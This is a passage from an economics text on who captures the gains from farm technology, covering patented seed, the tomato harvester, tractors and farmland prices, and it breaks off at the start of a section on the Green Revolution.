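| Bushels sold | 1,400 | 1,100 |
| Buyers' gain | $2,400 | $525 |
| Supplier's gain | $0 | $1,650 |
| Total surplus | $2,400 | $2,175 |

An economist who knows only that the new seed saves $2 a bushel, and assumes competitive pricing, will report the left-hand column. That overstates the total surplus by $225, because the fee keeps the crop's price up and buyers take less. It also credits buyers with $1,650 that went to the supplier. Another economist who looks only at the crop market, where the price falls by 50 cents, might report a gain of $525 and miss three quarters of the surplus.

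Moschini and Lapan found that conventional methods usually overestimate the total gain, by an amount that depends on demand. If the elasticity in the example were 0.5, the error in the total would be less than 3 per cent, but these methods would still assign most of the money to the wrong people. For the question of who captures the surplus, leaving out the supplier's income is a more serious mistake than overestimating the total.

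### Cotton and soybeans in the first years

Bt cotton went on sale in the United States in 1996. It carries a gene from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, that makes the plant poisonous to certain caterpillars, so farmers can spray less insecticide and lose less cotton. Monsanto, a chemical company, developed the gene, and Delta and Pine Land supplied the cotton varieties that carried it.

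Falck-Zepeda, Traxler and Nelson (2000), in *Surplus Distribution from the Introduction of a Biotechnology Innovation*, followed the approach of Moschini and Lapan. They estimated how far the seed lowered the cost of growing cotton, worked out what this did to the world price, and counted the suppliers' income from the patented seed as part of the surplus. Traxler and Falck-Zepeda set the results for 1996 beside those for 1997, in millions of dollars:

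| | Surplus in 1996 | Surplus in 1997 | Share in 1996 | Share in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US farmers | 140.8 | 80.0 | 59% | 42% |
| Monsanto | 49.8 | 67.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Seed companies | 13.1 | 17.7 | 5% | 9% |
| US consumers | 21.6 | 14.0 | 9% | 7% |
| Rest of the world, net | 15.0 | 11.2 | 6% | 6% |
| Total | 240.3 | 190.1 | 100% | 100% |

American farmers did best in the first year, as early adopters are expected to. The world price fell only a little, so they kept most of what the seed saved them. Foreign cotton growers lost $21.6 million in 1996 because they sold at the lower price without having the seed. Foreign buyers of cotton gained $36.5 million, leaving the rest of the world with a small net gain.

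Between the two years, the total surplus fell by about a fifth while Monsanto's income rose by about a third, and the suppliers' share of the surplus went from 26 to 45 per cent. Much of that change could be luck with the season. A seed company sets its price before planting and collects it however bad the caterpillars are, so farmers bear most of the variation from season to season. Two seasons are too few to show a trend in the suppliers' power.

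The estimates also depend heavily on assumptions, most clearly for herbicide-tolerant soybeans, which survive a weedkiller that destroys the plants around them. Falck-Zepeda and colleagues put the world surplus from these soybeans in 1997 at $1,061.7 million, with 76 per cent going to American farmers, 7 per cent to Monsanto and 3 per cent to seed companies. Price, Lin and colleagues (2003), in *Size and Distribution of Market Benefits From Adopting Biotech Crops*, put the surplus for the same crop and year at about $308 million, with 20 per cent going to American farmers and 68 per cent to the suppliers.

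The dollar estimates differ much more for farmers than for suppliers. Farmers gained about $807 million on one estimate and about $62 million on the other, a thirteenfold difference. For suppliers, the figures are roughly $106 million and $209 million. A supplier's income is largely a fee multiplied by the number of acres, both of which are fairly easy to find out, whereas estimates of farmers' gains depend on assumptions about how much the seed saved them and how far it lowered the crop's price.

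The USDA Economic Research Service, which published the later study, attributes such differences to the elasticities researchers use, their data on yields and pest-control costs, and their assumptions about how much foreign farmers benefit. The supply elasticity alone can change the result considerably. If the demand elasticity is 0.5 and the seed saves the same amount on every bushel, producers keep about two thirds of the gain left after the supplier's fee when the supply elasticity is 0.25, and one third when it is 1. The 76 per cent figure for the farmers' share comes from one model with one set of assumptions.

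### Engineered seed after a decade

Ciliberto, Moschini and Perry (2019), in *Valuing Product Innovation*, inferred the value of engineered corn and soybean seed from American farmers' purchases between 1996 and 2011, so they did not have to guess the yield gain. If many farmers choose a seed that costs more than an otherwise similar one, the extra trait must be worth at least the difference to them. Their statistical model, a nested logit, groups similar seeds and allows farmers to switch more readily within a group than between groups.

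They then used the model to simulate the market without the engineered traits. In their preferred version, they estimated the surplus for 2007 to 2011 at $5.18 billion a year. Seed manufacturers took 56 per cent of it, or about $2.9 billion a year, and farmers got about $2.3 billion.

The word "preferred" matters because the answer depends on what we assume farmers would have planted instead. Without engineered traits, companies would presumably have put more effort into conventional breeding, and better conventional seed would make the gain smaller. Berlan and Lewontin raised the same difficulty about hybrids.

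The study also divides the surplus only between the companies and the farmers who buy the seed, and doesn't trace what happens to the farmers' 44 per cent. If engineered seed has lowered the price of corn and soybeans, grain buyers have received some of the gain, and landowners may have received some of the rest through rising rents.

Even with patents, the companies left farmers a large part of the gain, probably mainly because some farms benefit more from the seed than others. For example, three farms of equal size might gain $10, $30 and $50 an acre from a pest-resistant seed because some have worse pests. Ignoring production costs, a single seller that must charge everyone the same price does best at $30, where two farms buy. It collects $60 of their $80 gain, and the farm with the worst pests keeps $20. The third farm plants ordinary seed, so its potential $10 gain is lost. If a rival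 then forces the price down to $10, all three farms buy, the total gain rises to $90 and the suppliers' share falls from 75 per cent to a third.

Ciliberto and colleagues found that the seed industry got more of its surplus from corn, while farmers got more of theirs from soybeans. Growers' alternatives to engineered seed may explain this difference. A soybean grower can plant ordinary soybeans and save seed for the following year, but a corn grower still has to buy hybrid seed, often from one of the same companies. This explanation is unproven, and other differences between the crops, such as the number of traits in each seed, may also matter.

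### What competition did to the suppliers' share

The estimates suggest that seed suppliers capture a larger share of the gains when they face fewer rivals. Hybrid seed cost Kansas farmers at most about a third of the value of the extra corn it grew, including the cost of producing the seed. Excluding the gains and losses of cotton buyers and foreign growers, suppliers of Bt cotton took 31 per cent of the gains they shared with American farmers in 1996 and 51 per cent in 1997. On roughly the same basis, suppliers of engineered corn and soybeans took 56 per cent a decade later.

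These numbers come from different crops and methods, and the soybean estimates for 1997 show how much such figures can vary. Better data might change the exact gaps but probably not the order, because the hybrid figure is so much lower.

Part of the larger share that companies capture on engineered seed covers research costs. Public experiment stations paid for much of the research behind hybrid corn, and a seed company could start with their breeding lines. Companies that developed engineered traits had to recover far more of the research cost from what they charged farmers. Over the life of a product, the difference in profit between the two industries is therefore smaller than the difference in shares. The source of research funding still affects who ends up with the gain, since farmers pay for the research on engineered traits through seed prices, while taxpayers paid for much of the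 research on hybrid corn.

Patents also make it harder to judge competition by counting sellers. The owner of an engineered trait often licenses it to rival seed companies, which pay a royalty on every bag. *Innovation, Licensing, and Competition* (Moschini and Perry, 2024) models seed prices with these royalties included and uses farmers' purchases to estimate the royalties, which companies don't disclose. It finds that seed prices were well above the cost of producing the seed, and that royalties accounted for a significant part of the gap.

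Royalties also weaken the incentive to cut prices. When a trait owner loses a customer to a company that sells the same trait, it still collects the royalty, so it has less to gain from undercutting that company. The rival, in turn, can't profitably sell seed for less than the royalty it owes. A farmer choosing among ten brands of seed may be paying the same patent holder whichever he buys. The 50 producers in the 1941 Iowa yield trials, by contrast, could use public lines without owing one another anything.

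## Tractors and the tomato harvester

Economists call seed and fertiliser divisible tools because a farmer can buy enough for one acre or for a thousand. They call machinery bulky because a farmer can't buy a tenth of a tractor. A bulky tool costs a lot up front and then makes each acre cheaper to farm, so it pays only on a farm above a certain size. The National Research Council's *Publicly Funded Agricultural Research and the Changing Structure of U.S. Agriculture* (2002) adds that people who buy machinery have an extra reason to enlarge their farms, because they want to make full use of it.

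Machines also replace people. The mechanical tomato harvester, which took over California's crop in the second half of the 1960s, put hired pickers out of work, and they had no say in whether growers adopted it.

### The end of the bracero programme

From 1942 to 1964 the bracero programme brought Mexican workers to the United States for seasonal farm jobs. Immigrants supplied 80 to 90 per cent of the labour for California's processing tomatoes, which go into cans and ketchup. The government ended the programme hoping to improve conditions for the farm workers who remained.

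By then growers could already buy a tomato harvester. According to Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016), the engineer Colby Lorenzen and the plant breeder Jack Hanna began work on it in 1949 at the University of California's Davis campus. Hand pickers can return to a field as the fruit ripens, but the harvester goes through only once, so Hanna bred a tough variety whose fruit all ripened at the same time.

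*Contradictory Impacts*, The Henry Ford museum's history of the tomato harvester, counts 25 of the machines in 1961, 250 in 1965 and 512 in 1966. They picked 0.5 per cent of the crop in 1961, 20 per cent in 1965, 70 per cent in 1966 and practically all of it by 1970. By comparison, even in Iowa, hybrid corn took four years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its eventual maximum use.

In 1965 a machine crew picked 0.35 tons of tomatoes an hour per worker, against 0.19 tons for a good hand picker. Harvesting cost about $9.84 a ton by machine and about $17 by hand. Hand pickers still harvested at least three quarters of the crop that year, so a grower with a machine could earn an early adopter's profit, though it can't have lasted more than a season or two.

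Some of the saving came from paying the people who sorted tomatoes on the machine less than hand pickers had earned. A lower wage moves money from workers to growers and their customers without creating any surplus, so the $7 overstates what the machine itself contributed.

### What the pickers lost

Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, compared the gains from the harvester with total public and private spending on its development. They estimated a gross return of about 1,000 per cent, and found that it would still have been highly favourable after compensating the displaced pickers for their lost wages. The pickers received no compensation and had no organisation to demand it. Schmitz and Seckler called for policies that would share the costs and benefits of new technology more equally.

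A project can pass this test and still do a great deal of harm, because research often costs little compared with the savings it produces. Suppose that $1 of research saves growers and tomato buyers $10, and that pickers lose $6. The return after compensating the pickers is still 400 per cent, even though they lost more than half of what everyone else gained. A high return is therefore a poor guide to the size of the wage loss.

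That loss is hard to measure, partly because the industry grew. *Economic Impacts on Consumers, Growers, and Processors Resulting from Mechanical Tomato Harvesting*, by Kim, Schaible and colleagues, reports that California's tomato acreage rose from 130,000 in 1960 to 270,000 in 1977. In 1965 an acre took 113 hours to harvest by hand and 61 by machine. At those rates, the 1960 crop would have taken 14.7 million hours to harvest by hand and the 1977 crop 16.5 million hours by machine, so growth in acreage could more than offset the hours saved on each acre. The 1977 figure would be lower if machine crews had shrunk since 1965.

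The canneries also hired more people as the crop expanded, and *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*, in the farm economics magazine *Choices*, treats the net effect on farm workers as unknown. But a family that had pieced together a year's income from successive harvests couldn't necessarily take a cannery job in a different town. *No Hands Touch the Land*, in the activist magazine *Science for the People*, cites William Metzler, an agricultural economist at Berkeley, who reported that mechanisation had shortened farm workers' working year and that welfare had become "part of the annual life pattern of many farm families".

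### Why wages didn't rise when the braceros left

Most of the people who picked tomatoes before 1965 lost the work because the law changed, before the machine had spread. If growers had kept farming the same way with fewer workers, they would have had to pay the remaining ones more. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) tested whether they did. The end of the bracero programme excluded almost half a million workers, and some states had relied on them much more than others. If the policy had worked as intended, pay and employment should have improved most in the states that lost the most workers. The study found no effect distinguishable from zero.

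In a 2017 working paper, Clemens, Lewis and Postel identify two important reasons: farmers adopted methods that needed less labour, and they switched to other crops. In supply and demand terms, the elasticity of substitution between labour and machinery was high, and tomato growers could replace many pickers with the harvester once it was on sale.

The comparison is between whole states, where tomatoes were one crop among many, so it could miss a loss or gain in tomato pickers' wages. The result still means we should count, as part of the harvester's cost to workers, the higher wage that domestic pickers would have earned after 1964 if growers had had no alternative.

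### Where the saving went

For the same reason, any estimate of the gains depends on what hand-picking would have cost without the machine. Kim and colleagues estimated the gains from 1960 to 1977 under four assumptions about that cost. The last column gives an earlier estimate for growers by the economists John Brandt and Ben French. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Wage costs without the harvester | Consumers | Processors | Growers | Growers, earlier estimate |
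|---|---|---|---|---|
| As actually experienced | 297 | 70 | 70 | –62 |
| 30% higher | 444 | 108 | 109 | –10 |
| 60% higher | 579 | 146 | 146 | 78 |
| Twice as high | 733 | 197 | 197 | 164 |

Consumers got about two thirds of the total in every case. The processors, which can tomatoes or make them into sauce, got a share because there were few of them and most followed a leader's price. A market with only a few buyers is called an oligopsony. A company that buys a large part of the crop knows that buying more will raise the price of every ton, so it buys less and pays less than the tomatoes are worth to it.

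If the processors act together as a single buyer, the gap equals the price they pay growers divided by the elasticity of supply. In 1977 growers received $32.06 a ton, adjusted for inflation, and the elasticity was 1.627, so the gap was $19.70. Kim and colleagues concluded that growers would have received $51.76 in a competitive market. That is probably too high, because any rivalry among processors would have narrowed the gap, and growers offered more would have planted more, bringing the price back down.

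With straight-line supply, the model calculates the processors' and growers' gains from the slope of the same supply curve, so the two columns have to come out almost equal. Their similarity isn't evidence that processors and growers bargained as equals.

The growers' gain is the least certain part of the table. Kim and colleagues rejected Brandt and French's supply curve because it implied that farmers would grow some tomatoes for nothing. They replaced it with one in which the harvester saves the same amount on every ton. But producers as a group always gain under that assumption, as the earlier discussion of hauling grain showed, and it doesn't suit a machine that is cheap to run on a large field and expensive on a small one. Their objection to the earlier estimate is a good one, but it is still hard to say whether growers as a group came out ahead.

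Neither estimate separates out the machine makers' share, but a rough calculation suggests that it was small. If growers planted about as many acres in 1966 as in 1964, each harvester picked nearly 200 acres, or a little over 4,000 tons. At $7 a ton, each machine saved about $30,000 a season. The $9.84 cost of machine harvesting presumably includes the price of the machine, so the $30,000 would have gone to others. Blackwelder, the California company that sold the first harvesters, had built on university research, and by 1966 the FMC Corporation was selling a competing model.

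### Fewer growers and larger fields

In 1964, 1,072 California farmers grew 143,000 acres of processing tomatoes, about 130 acres each. By 1975 there were 845, with an average of 354 acres. A harvester that could pick 200 acres in a season was too big for the average grower of 1964. It also replaced a cost paid by the ton with one paid in advance. Only farmers with enough land for other crops could safely take on that debt, because one bad tomato season might otherwise ruin them.

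But most of the increase in acreage per grower came from the growth of the industry. If all 1,072 growers had stayed and shared the 1975 acreage, they would have averaged about 280 acres each. The news organisation FERN reports that the harvester soon displaced 80 per cent of the state's tomato growers. The counts for 1964 and 1975 show a fall of about a fifth, so the 80 per cent figure could be right only with a different starting year, a later end year or a wider definition of a grower.

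FERN also relays a claim that the tomato crop would have moved from California to Mexico without the harvester. If that is right, some growers stayed in business because of the machine, and the comparison with 1964 makes the harvester look worse for them than it was.

Activists sued the University of California in 1979, arguing that it had misused research programmes meant to help small farmers. They lost, but the case led to funding for local food programmes and, later, sustainable ones.

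### The farm size at which a tractor paid

Tractors spread much more slowly than tomato harvesters. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, report that 3.6 per cent of American farms had a tractor in 1920, 23 per cent in 1940 and 72 per cent in 1959. Larger farms bought first, so these figures understate the change. Tractors supplied 11 per cent of the pulling power on farms in 1920, 65 per cent in 1940 and 97 per cent in 1960.

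Economic historians have often explained the delay in adopting tractors with a threshold farm size, as Paul David did for the mechanical reaper. Suppose a tractor costs $300 a year to own and saves $2 per acre compared with horses. It saves money on any farm larger than 150 acres ($300 divided by $2). As tractors become cheaper or wages rise, the threshold falls and smaller farms adopt them.

Olmstead and Rhode found several problems with this explanation. A farmer below the threshold could rent or buy more land, and many did. In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the tractor owners who called their machines profitable had added land, an average of 120 acres. In the Dakotas, 44 per cent of adopters had added land, an average of 139 acres.

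Tractor owners could also plough for their neighbours. In studies from 1915 to 1922, 40 per cent or more of tractors did some work for hire, and owners with small farms were the most likely to offer it. By 1940 about a quarter of American farms had neither a tractor nor a draft animal, probably in many cases because they hired a contractor. Hiring makes a bulky tool partly divisible, because a farm can pay for only the work it needs. But the National Research Council points out that hiring generally costs more per acre than owning, so it narrows the gap between large and small farms without closing it.

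Olmstead and Rhode used state data from 1920 to 1959 to jointly estimate the effect of farm size on tractor adoption and the effect of adoption on farm size. They measured adoption as the odds, the number of farms with a tractor divided by the number without. Ten per cent more cropland per farm raised the odds by about 8 per cent, and doubling the odds raised cropland per farm by about 18 per cent. Growing farms explain only about 8 per cent of the rise in adoption over the period, and the falling price of tractors and fuel relative to wages explains another 22 per cent. Most of the rest probably reflects better machines and the spread of knowledge about them. Early tractors couldn't cultivate between rows of growing corn, for instance, so farmers who bought one had to keep their horses.

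### How cheap horses protected the laggards

In Cochrane's cycle, a laggard's costs stay the same while the price of the crop falls. Tractors were different because the old technology got cheaper too. Farm horses had few other uses, and breeders couldn't quickly reduce the supply, so the price of horses fell as tractors spread. By 1925 a mature horse was worth less than half its 1915 price, after inflation. Hay also became cheaper.

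In the $10 crop example, suppose horses and their feed account for $3 of the old cost and both halve in price. The laggard can now grow a bushel for $8.50. When the crop price reaches $8, he loses 50 cents a bushel instead of $2, and he may well carry on for years. Cheaper horses also reduce the tractor's advantage. If they cut its saving from $2 to $1.50 an acre, the farm size at which a tractor pays rises from 150 acres to 200.

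Olmstead and Rhode think this is why so many studies found little difference in cost between horses and tractors. Changes in the horse market removed part of the early adopter's advantage, whatever happened to the price of wheat. The early adopter could still work more land with the same family, which could raise the farmer's income even if each acre cost no less to farm.

This protection extended even to regions with few tractors. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but the price of horses there had already fallen by half since 1920. Caterpillar's dealers in California pushed prices down further, to the benefit of southern farmers, by shipping the horses they took as trade-ins to the South.

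The losses fell on farmers who owned horses, whose animals collapsed in value, and on breeders, who lost their trade. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks typically fell by more than two thirds in the decade to the mid-1920s. Breeders saw the decline coming well before most farmers owned a tractor. Horses and mules still supplied 60 per cent of the power on farms in 1930, but for several years they had made up less than a third of the power farmers were adding.

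### Tractor makers

Tractors became cheaper because so many companies started making them. There were 6 manufacturers in 1905, 61 in 1915 and 186 in 1921. Then farm incomes collapsed, and in January 1922 Henry Ford cut the price of his best-selling Fordson from $625 to $395. About two thirds of the manufacturers had left the business by 1924.

Farmers benefited from that price war, but it left fewer companies to compete. By 1929 International Harvester had 60 per cent of the market for wheeled tractors and Deere had 21 per cent. When farm prices collapsed again between 1929 and 1933, tractor prices barely changed, so tractors became more expensive relative to everything else and adoption slowed. Even so, tractor makers' revenue was small relative to the farm economy. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that farmers spent about $2.2 billion on tractors in 1955, about 6 per cent of their production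 and living expenses. Half of that went on fuel and lubrication, and only $700 million on the machines.

### Land that had fed horses

A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. Around 1915, American farmers used 93 million acres to feed horses and mules, including 14 million for animals in cities and mines. By 1960 they needed only 5 million acres. Tractors also freed most of the 80 million acres of pasture that farm horses had grazed, mainly for use by cattle.

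Between 1915 and 1930 farmers stopped growing horse feed on 28 million acres. Tractors can account for at most 16 million of those, because the other 12 million had fed animals off the farm, most of which cars and trucks replaced. For landowners, the freed land was like a large new supply, which holds down rents and land values. It affected food prices as a rise in yields would have. That may help explain why crop prices fell during the 1920s while yields were roughly flat, which is a difficulty for the treadmill argument. With the elasticity of 0.25 that Lopes and Schuh used for American demand, each extra 1 per cent of food lowers the price by about 4 per cent. Olmstead and Rhode say that the freed land "almost surely" depressed prices, but they don't measure by how much. The end of wartime demand must also have played a large part.

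The price fall and the labour saving together pushed people out of farming. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors had cut the labour needed on farms by the equivalent of 1.7 million workers, or 24 per cent of that year's farm workforce. Because the number of workers per farm had stayed close to two for fifty years, they reasoned that fewer workers meant fewer farms, and calculated that 956,000 more farms would have existed without the tractor. The average farm would then have had 239 acres instead of 297. By this calculation, which they acknowledge is crude, the tractor accounts for 37 per cent of the growth in average farm size between 1910 and 1960.

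### Small farms and cheap tools

Divisible tools such as seeds and chemicals are often better for small farms, but a farmer still has to learn how to use them, and the learning takes about as long for ten acres as for five hundred. In a 1988 analysis that the National Research Council summarises, Richard Just and David Zilberman considered a divisible tool that is more profitable than the old method but riskier. The smallest farms can't cover the fixed cost of learning and don't adopt it. Slightly larger farms would like to adopt it but can't borrow enough. Middle-sized farms adopt it fully or nearly so, and the largest may adopt it on only part of their land to limit the risk.

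Suppose that learning to use the tool costs a farmer $200 a year in time and advice, and that the tool saves $2 a bushel. A farm that grows 1,000 bushels gains $1,800 a year by adopting it. A farm that grows 80 bushels would save $160 and spend $200, so it keeps the old method. Then the larger farms' extra output lowers the price by $1.50 a bushel, and the small farm loses $120 a year, though adopting the tool would still cost it more than it saved.

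In Cochrane's cycle, a farmer who lags behind can cut his losses by adopting late. A farmer who can't adopt even late is worse off than if nobody had invented the tool. Just and Zilberman's analysis suggests that the biggest winners are farms large enough to adopt fully and small enough not to worry about the risk.

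## Farmland prices in the United States

The price of American farmland rose from about $32 an acre in 1940 to $146 in 1965. Farm income also rose during the first ten years, but between 1950 and 1965 the price of land more than doubled while net farm income per acre grew by only 17 per cent. *Factors Affecting Farmland Values in the United States* (Reynolds and Timmons, 1969) examines why land prices rose so much faster than income. Herdt and Cochrane had already proposed technology as the explanation. If landowners capture the gain from better tools, the price of land should rise.

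### From rent to land price

Someone who buys a field is paying for the returns it will bring every year from then on. If those returns never change, the standard formula is:

price = yearly return / r

Here r is the interest rate the buyer could earn elsewhere. An acre that returns $10 a year is worth $200 at 5 per cent, because $200 in another investment would also earn $10 a year. If a new tool adds $2 to the yearly return and buyers expect the increase to last, the price rises by $40 at once.

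If buyers expect returns to grow at a yearly rate g, the price becomes the return divided by (r − g), so the same acre is worth about $333 at an expected growth rate of 2 per cent. Land prices can therefore rise while farm income stays flat, if buyers come to expect faster growth.

### Herdt and Cochrane's evidence

According to Espel's summary in *A Conversation Between Buyers and Sellers of Land* (1981), Herdt and Cochrane thought that investors joined farmers in bidding for land because they hoped to sell it later at a profit. In Herdt and Cochrane's view, the main reason for this hope was technology, backed by price supports. Their argument assumes that technology keeps improving and that the price supports stay.

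They tested it on data for 1913 to 1962 with two equations, one for sellers and one for buyers. In the sellers' equation, the number of farms for sale depended on the price of land, interest rates, unemployment and the amount of land in farms. In the buyers' equation, the price buyers would pay depended on the number of farms sold, interest rates, the general price level, the ratio of crop prices to farmers' costs, the amount of urban land, and the Department of Agriculture's index of farm productivity, which they used to represent technology. They estimated the equations together because land prices and sales affect each other.

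In the first regression, better technology appeared to lower land prices. The productivity index and the amount of urban land had risen together, so the regression could not reliably separate their effects. When Herdt and Cochrane dropped urban land, each additional point on the productivity index was associated with an increase of about $1.70 in the price of an acre, and they judged technology "decisively the most important" influence on demand. But without urban land in the regression, the technology estimate may include some of the effect of growing towns. In both versions, higher interest rates were associated with higher land prices, the opposite of what the formula predicts.

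Lee (1980), in *Farm Technological Change and Farm Land Prices*, objected that a single productivity index doesn't separate tools that save land from tools that raise all productivity, even though the difference can decide whether rents rise or fall. Lee measured the two effects separately for Japanese rice land and found that technical change lowered the value of an extra plot through most of the 1960s, by up to nearly 5 per cent a year, and raised it by more than 7 per cent a year in the early 1970s.

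### The Iowa study

Reynolds and Timmons measured technology by the hours of labour farmers used per acre. Between 1933 and 1965, a 10 per cent cut in those hours was associated with a 5.1 per cent rise in land values.

The effect in the Iowa model works differently from the one in Herdt and Cochrane. Fewer hours of labour go with fewer farms for sale, and that shortage raises the price. Technology has no direct effect on what a buyer will bid. The 5.1 per cent is therefore weak evidence on whether better tools made land more profitable, and it gives Herdt and Cochrane less independent support than it appears to.

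The study has stronger evidence on government payments. An extra $1 an acre for taking land out of production raised the value of an acre by about $12, roughly what the formula gives at an interest rate of 8 per cent. An extra $1 of net farm income, which also has to pay for the farmer's work and equipment, raised it by only a little over $2. Reynolds and Timmons also cite estimates that the right to grow a supported crop in North Carolina was worth $1,139 an acre for tobacco and $463 for cotton, several times the price of an average acre of American farmland.

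They expected technology to lower land values on its own and to raise them only in combination with price supports. They couldn't test this because their data began in 1933, the year federal crop controls started, so there were no earlier years to compare.

### The same models in other years

Pope, Kramer and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of U.S. Farmland Prices*, added data up to 1972 to several land-price models, including both of these. Many of the estimated effects changed sign. Technology still raised land prices in Herdt and Cochrane's model, but the model forecast badly. Its best forecast for 1975 was $269 an acre, compared with an actual figure of $340.

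In *Four Econometric Models of the U.S. Farmland Market*, a re-examination for the Department of Agriculture, Widdows, Doll and Veld (1982) extended the data to 1978, also split them into shorter periods, and concluded that none of the four models held up. The table gives their results for technology in Herdt and Cochrane's model, as the change in land price, in dollars per acre, associated with a one-point rise in the productivity index. The first row is the original estimate.

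| Years | Urban land included | Urban land left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1913–62 | –1.16 | 1.70 |
| 1937–78 | 0.67 | –1.08 |
| 1937–52 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| 1950–65 | 2.42 | 2.44 |
| 1963–78 | 2.45 | 1.83 |

Of the new estimates, only the two for 1950 to 1965 are positive and large compared with their margins of error. They are almost identical, so the growth of towns probably doesn't explain them.

The government was holding farm prices up in those years. Nelson and Cochrane, in *Economic Consequences of Federal Farm Commodity Programs, 1953-72*, estimated that federal programmes kept farm prices and incomes higher from 1953 to 1965 than they would have been otherwise. The higher prices encouraged so much extra output that from 1968 to 1972 prices were lower than they would have been without the programmes. So technology had its clearest effect on land prices when price supports helped farmers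 most, as Herdt and Cochrane's theory implies. This is suggestive at best, because that sixteen-year period differs from the others in many ways.

Widdows and colleagues also counted how often each influence had the expected effect across the models. Land earnings did in 15 of 17 cases, the productivity index in 4 of 6, and interest rates in 11 of 22, which is no better than chance. The evidence that land prices follow land earnings is therefore much better than the evidence that technology raises those earnings.

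### Other reasons land became expensive

Stam, in *Credit as a Factor Influencing Farmland Values*, reports that the price of an acre of farmland rose by 320 per cent between 1970 and 1982, while prices in general rose by 138 per cent. Land then lost 27 per cent of its value by 1987. Farmers did not lose any technology in those five years, so something else must have driven much of the boom and the fall.

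Exports are one possible explanation for rising farmland prices. In *Agricultural land rents and factor reallocation in a growing U.S. economy*, Sukhum built a model of the whole economy and attributed the growth in land prices between 1976 and 1980 largely to foreign demand. Like price supports, strong exports can keep extra output from pushing down the crop price.

Inflation may also have mattered. Espel found that when inflation speeds up, interest rates on farm loans rise only after a delay, and land prices jump in the meantime. In the formula, if expected growth in returns rises from 2 to 3 per cent while the interest rate stays at 5 per cent, the price of an acre that returns $10 rises from $333 to $500. Other economists disagreed. In a 1986 study that Stam summarises, Julian Alston found that growth in rents explained most of the real rise in land prices from 1963 to 1982, and that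 expected inflation had a small negative effect.

Some economists blamed easy credit for rising land prices. In 1971 the government allowed the Federal Land Banks, a network of farm lenders, to lend up to 85 per cent of a farm's market value, up from 65 per cent of its agricultural value, which was usually lower. Lending then grew rapidly, but this doesn't show that credit raised prices, because higher land prices also make people borrow more. Towns also competed for land, taking about a million acres of farmland a year in the 1960s.

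Larger machines also raised land prices, and this effect could begin without price supports. Reynolds and Timmons repeat an example from the economist Luther Tweeten. A farmer with 200 acres takes in $55 an acre and spends $30 on operating costs and $10 on overheads such as machinery, which leaves $15 for the land. At a 5 per cent return, that makes an acre worth $300. He could farm the 40 acres next door with the machines he already has, so his overheads there would be only $5 an acre. That would leave $20 for the land, so he could pay $400 an acre. In 1965, 54 per cent of farmland purchases were made to enlarge a farm.

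The neighbour who sells those 40 acres can therefore collect part of the gain from the buyer's tractor. But if every farm expands and costs fall everywhere, competition lowers the crop price, and the extra $100 an acre shrinks unless something holds that price up.

### How much reaches the landlord

Landowners might get only part of a higher return. Farm subsidies are a good way to measure their share, because economists can see how much money each farm receives. The standard theory predicts that landlords will take the whole subsidy by raising the rent, as in Levins's account of farmers bidding for an acre of corn.

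Kirwan (2009), in *The Incidence of U.S. Agricultural Subsidies on Farmland Rental Rates*, found that landowners received 25 per cent of the subsidy and tenants kept 75 per cent. A 1996 law had changed subsidies according to the crops each farm had grown in the past, so some farms gained more than others for reasons unrelated to their current farming. Kirwan compared rents on nearly 60,000 farms in 1992 and 1997. Because he followed the same farms over time, good soil, which raises both rents and subsidies, couldn't distort the result. As a check, he separately estimated the change in tenants' earnings. For each extra dollar of subsidy, rents rose by 20 to 25 cents and tenants' net returns by 70 to 75 cents, which together account for nearly the whole dollar.

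Kirwan's explanation is weak competition among tenants. An owner in a distant city may know only one or two farmers able to take on the field, and an empty field earns no rent. He found that landowners got a larger share where the rental market was more competitive. Kirwan and Roberts's *Who Really Benefits from Agricultural Subsidies?* estimates the landlord's share at 10 to 25 cents of each subsidy dollar, using data on individual fields. When a tenant's farm doubled in size, the landlord's share fell by 5 to 15 cents. The machines that led farms to merge may have weakened landlords' bargaining position by leaving fewer farmers to bid for each field.

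A subsidy on each bushel sold resembles a cost-cutting tool more closely than a subsidy on past crops does because, like the tool, it raises the margin on every bushel and encourages farmers to grow more. Hendricks, Janzen and Dhuyvetter report that Alston's version of Floyd's model, with rough elasticities, implies that 39 to 58 per cent of such a subsidy goes to land rents. The rest goes to buyers or to the suppliers of other inputs.

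On this evidence, landowners collect perhaps a quarter to a half of what a tool adds to farm income, so Herdt and Cochrane were wrong to say they collect all of it. They were right that price supports mattered, although strong exports could also keep crop prices up. When nothing keeps prices up, landlords and tenants have little extra income to divide, and rents can fall.

### What farm families earned

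Herdt and Cochrane's conclusion that farm operators don't benefit seems hard to reconcile with the rise in their incomes. Gardner (2002), in *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century*, found that the average farm family had a lower income than other families in 1950 and a higher one by the late 1990s. Over the century, the real price of farm products fell by half.

Much of the improvement came from work outside farming. The USDA Economic Research Service reports that in 1930 roughly one farm operator in three spent 100 days or more working elsewhere. By 2000, 93 per cent of farms had some income from outside the farm. A farmer who can take a job in town won't stay in farming for much less than the job pays. In Levins's account, bidding for land leaves farmers with just enough to keep them from quitting. That minimum rose with wages in the rest of the economy, so farm incomes could catch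 up even if farmers kept none of the gain from their own tools.

The comparison also leaves out the people who quit. The country has lost two thirds of its farms since 1920, and many farmers left because of debt or low prices. Gardner notes that the families who remained had more wealth and income than other Americans. Real estate makes up about three quarters of the farm sector's wealth, so a good part of that lead probably came from owning land, a gain that tenants did not get.

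## High-yielding wheat and rice in the Green Revolution

American farmers bought their tractors and engineered seed from companies that kept part of the surplus. The short wheat and rice varieties of the Green Revolution, which spread through Asia and Latin America from the mid-1960s, came from public institutes that gave them away. Almost all of the surplus therefore went to growers, food buyers, landowners and farm workers, in shares that differed a good deal from place to place.

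### Short plants, water and fertiliser

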